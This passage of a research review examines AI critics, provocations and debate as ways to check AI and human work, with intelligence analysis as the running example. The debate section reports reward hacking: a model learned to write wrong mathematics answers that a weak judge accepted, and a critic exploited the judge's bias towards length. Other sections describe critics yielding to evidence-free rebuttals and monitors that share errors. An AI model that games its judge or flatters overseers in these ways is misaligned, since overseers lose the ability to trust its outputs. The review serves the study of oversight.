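The favourable evidence comes from participants' comments. One said that a provocation helped to counter their assumption that the good a grant does rises in proportion to its size. Another had not considered that a new charity would have had no chance to build a track record. A third dismissed a criticism of using box-office takings, but only after thinking about what exploring the issue further would involve.

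These examples suggest that provocations can prompt useful thoughts, but they don't show how often. The researchers presented only examples of a kind they had not seen in the other group. When they counted several types of spoken remark in both groups, they found no significant difference.

They identified five factors that shaped people's responses:

- *Urgency.* People thought provocations would suit a large project but put off someone doing a quick job.
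- *Importance.* They took the choice of charities more seriously than the choice of films, and expected to pay more attention to provocations when a mistake could do harm.
- *Expertise.* Provocations helped people with unfamiliar subjects. One participant with relevant knowledge said they only reflected what they already knew.
- *Actionability.* Some people wanted a button that would carry out the suggestion. Others valued a provocation that left them with more questions.
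- *Responsibility.* People disagreed about which decisions they should check themselves. One would have gone back over the entire list in case the AI had failed to ask about something.

An intelligence analyst often works to a tight deadline on a familiar subject, two of the conditions in which provocations seemed least useful. But the stakes may give the analyst more reason to read them.

The study could not show whether provocations led to better decisions, because the tasks had no correct answers and the researchers told participants so. More varied shortlists are not necessarily better, since the shortlists would probably have varied even more if the software had suggested criteria at random.

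### Provocations written for one field

Von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* that experts might find provocations more useful if developers wrote them for a single field. They draw on two systems they helped build. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask viewers whether their interpretation changes when they learn that the artist worked during a revolution. Privy helps software developers plan for privacy risks. It makes them judge how relevant and severe each risk is, and phrases possible remedies as questions.

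Both systems require users to write down their own thoughts before getting more help. Some users found this engaging and noticed things they had not considered. Others were frustrated because they wanted an authoritative interpretation of the painting or a finished privacy review.

Provocations based on intelligence practice could be much more useful to an intelligence service than general-purpose ones. The Marovia team could easily agree with a general suggestion to consider other explanations and then ignore it. A more specific provocation might give them a question they could check, such as who owns the newspaper that reported the soldiers' leave.

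Von Davier and colleagues did not compare specialised provocations with general ones, but they "speculate" that general ones would have prompted less reflection. Their evidence comes from small evaluations in which 13 people used ArtBot and 12 used the AI version of Privy.

They also observed that people who knew the subject well sometimes found the provocations condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes treated the system as an expert and may have given its suggestions too much weight. Specialised knowledge may make this problem worse. A junior analyst could therefore learn to question an AI's draft but accept its criticism without scrutiny.

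### Recommender, analyser or devil's advocate

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task with right answers. In a pilot, people got about 80 per cent right. In the experiment, each person chose a category, saw the AI's contribution and then made a final choice.

The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it gave its own answer and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the person's choice and marked another category to consider, even when its own answer matched the person's.

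The researchers used two AIs, one right on 90 per cent of the items and the other on 65 per cent, and told participants how accurate theirs was. The table gives the main statistically significant differences.

| Measure | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat both other roles | Analyser beat devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Lower with devil's advocate than analyser | Lower with analyser and devil's advocate than recommender |
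| Under-reliance | Lower with recommender than both other roles | Higher with devil's advocate |

The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance in some comparisons but never came out ahead on accuracy. The way the researchers defined their measures helps to explain this. They counted over-reliance as the share of wrong final answers on items the AI got wrong, and under-reliance as the share of wrong final answers on items it got right. A person's total number of errors, E, is therefore:

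E = (W × O) + (R × U)

The more accurate AI got 18 items right and 2 wrong, so a devil's advocate that raises under-reliance on the right items by one percentage point has to cut over-reliance on the wrong items by nine points to keep the total number of errors the same. With the less accurate AI, which got 13 right and 7 wrong, it has to cut over-reliance by about two points.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate may still suit high-risk decisions where over-reliance is the main danger, even if the AI is accurate. That makes sense only if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The measure of over-reliance on the more accurate AI is also imprecise, because each person saw only two items that this AI got wrong.

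The AI models were old even in 2024. The more accurate one used BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the other used logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Neither could explain an objection in a sentence or answer a reply, so the experiment is better evidence about the rule of always objecting than about how well a modern AI can argue. No group worked without AI, so comparing the roles does not show whether the devil's advocate was better than no help.

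### Prompts tested on planted mistakes

A larger experiment tested whether prompts help people notice mistakes in an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

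People rated how ready the work was, answered any prompts they were given, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group got no prompts. A second had to say what the AI had assumed at a particular step, with possible answers written by GPT-4o. A third had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth got both kinds of prompt. People given prompts had to do the criticising themselves, whereas Sarkar's provocateur supplies a criticism.

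People who got the assumption prompts changed their ratings more often than people who got no prompts. They also gave more accurate feedback and relied on the AI less than people who got the what-if prompts. But no prompted group differed significantly from the group without prompts in accuracy or over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption prompts reduced over-reliance, but the significant difference was from the what-if prompts, which may themselves have increased it.

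In a further analysis that adjusted for differences among people and tasks, the reported odds of accurate feedback with assumption prompts were less than half the odds with no prompt, which would mean the prompts did harm. But this analysis puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It also finds higher accuracy on tasks with planted mistakes, where the raw accuracy was lower. The researchers may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round, in which case the result would favour assumption prompts. Until they clear this up, the result is not safe to rely on in either direction.

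People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve accuracy. As in the group experiments, users' ratings did not reliably indicate what worked.

A written procedure may also provide much of what an AI critic offers. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students propose a new website for reporting problems such as potholes to a city government. When reviewing their proposals, some students reflected without guidance, and others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest got two rounds of objections from an AI agent, which spoke for those people and was told to be adversarial rather than polite.

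The written steps came from the agent's own instructions, so the experiment could separate the effect of the procedure from that of the AI. Students given either the steps or the agent reported more reconsideration and made more improvements to their proposals than students without guidance. The agent raised more conflicting views than the written steps, and students who used it generated and discarded more ideas. The design task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured changes to the proposals but not whether the agent's extra ideas were worth having. An intelligence service that mainly wants analysts to reconsider a draft may need only a page of questions.

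### Fatigue and false reassurance

People may stop reading provocations that appear all the time. One participant in Drosos and colleagues' study compared them to "fluff" text that software users learn to ignore, and several found some of the criticisms redundant. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate whether or not the AI was accurate.

None of these results measures a decline in attention. Drosos and colleagues gave each person a single task after a tutorial. Ghosh and colleagues gave everyone five tasks in the same order, so any decline would be hard to separate from differences between the tasks. They did not report how much time the prompts added. They found no significant difference between groups in overall mental load, although people rated the assumption prompts as less demanding than the combination of both. To measure fatigue,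 researchers would have to follow people through weeks of ordinary work and record how often they act on sound provocations. They could also test whether people pay more attention to an AI that stays silent when it has nothing useful to say.

A provocation could also do harm if people read it and assume that someone has checked the work. Drosos and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a chatbot that helped researchers write about the risks of their work could create a "false sense of due diligence". The most direct evidence on provocations comes from their own questionnaires, where people who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for those who didn't). They also agreed more that the system "provides security" (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 3).

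This is the opposite of what a provocation should do, but the evidence is weak. The questionnaires had 42 items, so about two would be expected to show a significant difference by chance. Four did, and none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The other two differences are also consistent with false reassurance, since they suggest that people with provocations felt less need to understand the data. But feeling more secure may have been reasonable if the provocations had already pointed out the main weaknesses.

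Experiments with other kinds of AI commentary have had mixed results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers, some of which were wrong, against source documents. Those who saw relevant passages from the source worked faster than those who had only the full document, and did about as well. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer also decided quickly, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. The explanation may have reassured them enough to skip the source.

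By contrast, AI explanations helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, a US law school entrance test. The AI alone got 60 per cent right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent right, and people who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent. Those with explanations were the best at recovering from the AI's mistakes, though they did so less than half the time. More text from an AI does not always make people less careful, but neither experiment tested criticisms.

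None of these experiments tested directly whether provocations give false reassurance. Researchers could do so by planting several mistakes in a draft, having the AI point out only some of them, and counting how many of the others people find with and without its help. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes and a reader working alone finds four. With the AI's help, the reader is shown three and accepts them all. If the reader then feels reassured and finds on average only 10% of the other seven, the total averages 3.7, slightly fewer than without the AI, even though everything the AI said was correct.

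## Experiments with AI models that criticise AI output

An AI's criticism can help people only if it is correct and concerns something that matters. Researchers usually measure this by *recall*, the share of real errors that a critic finds, and *precision*, the share of its objections that are sound. To calculate either, researchers have to know where the errors are, so most experiments use planted errors or questions with known answers.

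They have tested five main arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-review | A model checks its own answer in the conversation where it wrote it |
| Fresh copy | The same model sees the finished work in a new conversation |
| Different model | Another model, often from another company, reviews the work |
| Trained critic | Developers train a model specifically to find faults |
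| Debate | Two models argue, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right |

### Self-review

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise. Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models could not do this reliably and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

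A model may fail to correct its own error because it doesn't detect it, can't locate it or can't fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates these steps and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. If that is right, self-review will not automatically improve as models do.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether authorship itself matters by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in text supplied by someone else. Most models corrected the error more often in the other person's text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gives the average blind spot for 14 openly available models as 64.5 per cent, which means roughly that they missed nearly two-thirds of the errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. Adding "But" or "However" after the error made them more likely to correct it,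 so they had the necessary knowledge. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering, and such models may have a smaller blind spot.

### A fresh copy

Song tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The table gives averages per document.

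| Review | Planted errors found | Other objections |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, first review | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Same conversation, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| New conversation, with the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| New conversation, document only | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Reviewing again in the same conversation was clearly worse than reviewing in a new one. But a review in a new conversation was not significantly better than a single review in the original conversation. Song first reported a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant after Song excluded one set of reviews whose records could not be verified.

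The best of these critics found fewer than a third of the planted errors, and more than two-thirds of its objections matched none of them. Some of those objections may have been sound, because the documents could also contain mistakes that nobody had planted. Software matched objections to errors by location and wording, so it may also have missed some objections that did identify planted errors.

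### A different model

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same documents to models from Google and OpenAI. One review by a fresh copy and one by a different model together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh copies found 42.7 per cent.

The pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the benefit may have come from adding a better critic rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, did no better than the fresh copy. The second review also adds false objections, which someone has to check.

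### How many errors models share

A different model helps most if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of this agreement may come from especially tempting options or mistakes in the answer key, either of which would lead good models to choose the same option marked wrong.

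In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend and showed how it affects criticism. They had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

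Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

A = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share only to 8.2 per cent. In this example, improving the critics helps more than making their errors less correlated. If each model accepts 15 per cent of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, both accept 6.8 per cent.

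Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

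Larger panels have the same problem. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes to which their verdicts were equivalent:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. On 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On the questions where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Across three sets of questions, the effective number of independent judges was between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models and between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors were disagreements with common opinion rather than clear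 mistakes.

These tests gave models a short list of possible answers, but most intelligence questions are open-ended. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and counted the questions that every model got wrong, since voting cannot help with those. In one set of graduate-level science questions, there were almost none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form, but there were some when the models had to write their own answers.

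### Preference for their own work

Models often rate their own answers above those of other models. The cause may be favouritism or simple error, since a model that answers wrongly because it misunderstood the question will probably also misjudge another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by checking how often a judging model prefers wrong answers from other models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed almost 99 per cent of the apparent self-preference. On a broad multiple-choice test, however, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured their own answers.

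Critics may also favour AI writing in general. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave research papers written by AI higher scores than matched papers written by people. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared pairs of papers blind, and preferred the human paper in 57 per cent of judgements and the AI paper in 33 per cent. If the AI reviewers' preference extends to intelligence writing, an AI critic would be more lenient with drafts written by AI, which most need an independent check.

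### Trained critics and false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and then rated critiques of the code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs because they covered more points, so the raters also recorded invented bugs and nitpicks.

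OpenAI has since put a much more capable reviewer into daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to raise an objection only if its expected value, V, is positive:

V = (P × S) − K − ((1 − P) × F)

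Whether an objection is worth raising depends on the chance that it is correct, how much a correct objection saves, the effort of checking it and the extra harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a correct objection saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 5. The objection is then worth raising if it has at least a 23 per cent chance of being right. If checking takes 30 minutes, it needs a 54 per cent chance. An objection that an analyst can check only by asking for new satellite imagery would have to save much more.

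OpenAI's AI code reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, as well as inspect the proposed change. In the company's tests, this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. This suggests that most of the comments were useful, although programmers may sometimes make a harmless change just to satisfy a reviewer.

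The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the reviewer may miss mistakes that the model tends to make as an author. The reviewer's comments led to changes 46 per cent of the time on code written entirely by the AI and 53 per cent of the time on human code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less time to think, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code. Shared errors could explain both results, but AI-written code may also contain different kinds of bugs.

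A poor critic can be worse than none. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) tested critics that guide software as it searches for a good way to make predictions from a table of data. A small language model commented on each attempt, and the software used the comments to choose what to try next. On seven of eight datasets, the final result was worse than with no critic. In the worst case, the score was 0.68 with the critic and 0.93 with random search, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A somewhat larger critic usually did less damage, but one almost nine times the size of the first still made results worse on five of six datasets.

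Models can find faults while raising few false alarms, though. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would notice false premises in requests for recommendations. They noticed about 49 per cent of the false premises and objected to only 0.55 per cent of sound requests. An objection was therefore about 90 times as likely when the premise was false, a far higher likelihood ratio than for any of the imaginary critics used earlier to explain Bayes' rule. If 20 per cent of requests had a false premise, an objection would raise the chance of one to 96 per cent, while silence would lower it only to 11 per cent. But the researchers had created the false premises, which may be easier to recognise than a weak assumption in an expert's draft.

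### Debate before a judge

In AI debate, two models argue over an answer and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone can still recognise a good objection. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Much of that benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the text, so researchers now also test debates in which the judge has the same material.

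Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

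Where the critic helped, it raised judges' doubts mainly about wrong answers. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of these and rejected right answers about as often as before.

The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of the failed combinations, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. AI judges, like people, may put less effort into checking if another reviewer seems to have done it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five combinations, and the successful ones included the most capable models.

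Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful combinations, letting the two models rebut each other left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. An independent critique may therefore be enough for judging a single answer.

Developers also build teams of AI agents that discuss a problem and vote, sometimes with one agent in an adversarial role such as devil's advocate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a 2025 study that separated the effects of discussion and voting and found that voting produced most of the improvement. To show that an AI devil's advocate helps such a team, researchers would have to compare the team with the same number of agents that only vote.

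In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped human judges more consistently than AI judges. The experiments covered unfamiliar scientific subjects such as mirror life, and about half of the 507 human participants started with a false general belief about their subject. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false. People chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser arguing for one side, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

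These people were clearly more accurate after the debate than in their first impressions, but they were still right only a little more often than a coin toss would be. The group with a single adviser also started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though not significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48.

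In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training with the correct answers produced 77.3 per cent.

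The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. In early trials it learned to write longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Training a critic to persuade is therefore different from training it to be right, and the size of the difference depends on the judge's weaknesses.

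### Critics that give way

AI critics often give in too easily, unlike human devil's advocates. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, then answered the criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 points out of 10, and no paper's score fell. The study gives the share of papers whose scores rose as 81 per cent in the text and 89 per cent in a caption.

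Half a point is a modest change, but confidence alone should not sway a critic at all. The experiment did not include rebuttals with real evidence, so it could not show whether the models can tell a good reply from an empty one. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers did worse after reading authors' replies, and suggests that the reviewers defer too much.

AI critics also change their positions when other critics disagree. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true belief and others a false one, then put them on panels. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed sides during the discussion.

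| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges on varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges on varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong. On panels of different models, judges who were wrong gave way more often, although this reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. Using different models may therefore help protect a correct dissenter, even if it does little to reduce shared errors. However, the researchers assigned the judges their beliefs, and judges may behave differently when they reach a conclusion themselves.

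### From code and proofs to intelligence estimates

Most of the favourable results come from tasks with a quick and reliable check. If a critic says a program fails when a list is empty, anyone can run the program on an empty list. A computer can check each step of a formal proof. Such checks limit the damage from false objections and let developers train a critic on thousands of examples with known answers.

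Intelligence estimates seldom offer either advantage. If the Marovian ceasefire collapses after analysts called it very likely to hold, they may have reasoned badly, or this may be the one time in ten that a very likely outcome doesn't happen. An intelligence service would need many resolved forecasts to tell the difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could break an open-ended judgement into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they did not test this.

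Checking an intelligence estimate is partly like checking code. An AI critic can trace three reports to one newspaper, notice that two paragraphs give different dates, or find that a cited source does not support a sentence. Results from code are a reasonable guide to how well it will do these tasks if it can read the original reports, as OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole body of code. But they are a poor guide to whether it can judge how much the general's ambitions matter, or recognise that the most important fact is missing from every report.

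Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, because reviewers have to find weaknesses and judge which ones matter. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) traced AI reviewers' criticisms to the parts of the papers they came from, and found that the latest models draw heavily on the appendices. A mistake in an appendix can be serious, but a critic may also look there because faults are easy to find in detailed material. An AI reviewing an intelligence paper could similarly list many correct objections to footnotes without challenging a doubtful key judgement.

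Wang and colleagues found that AI reviewers also reacted to things that should not have mattered. Telling the reviewers that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by an average of 0.72 points, and rewording its claims more cautiously lowered it by 0.39. Gemini 2.5 penalised caution much more than boldness, while GPT 5.1 penalised both about equally. Intelligence analysts are supposed to express doubt, so a critic with Gemini's bias could encourage them to sound more certain than their evidence allows.

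Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to detect errors that two models share, even when nobody knows the right answer. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. An intelligence service could ask its AI critics, separately, whether the Marovian ceasefire is more likely than not to last until spring and whether it is more likely than not to collapse before then. But across the researchers' tests, such contradictions exposed between 5 and 78 per cent of the shared errors. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so two critics that are consistently wrong about the ceasefire would pass the check.
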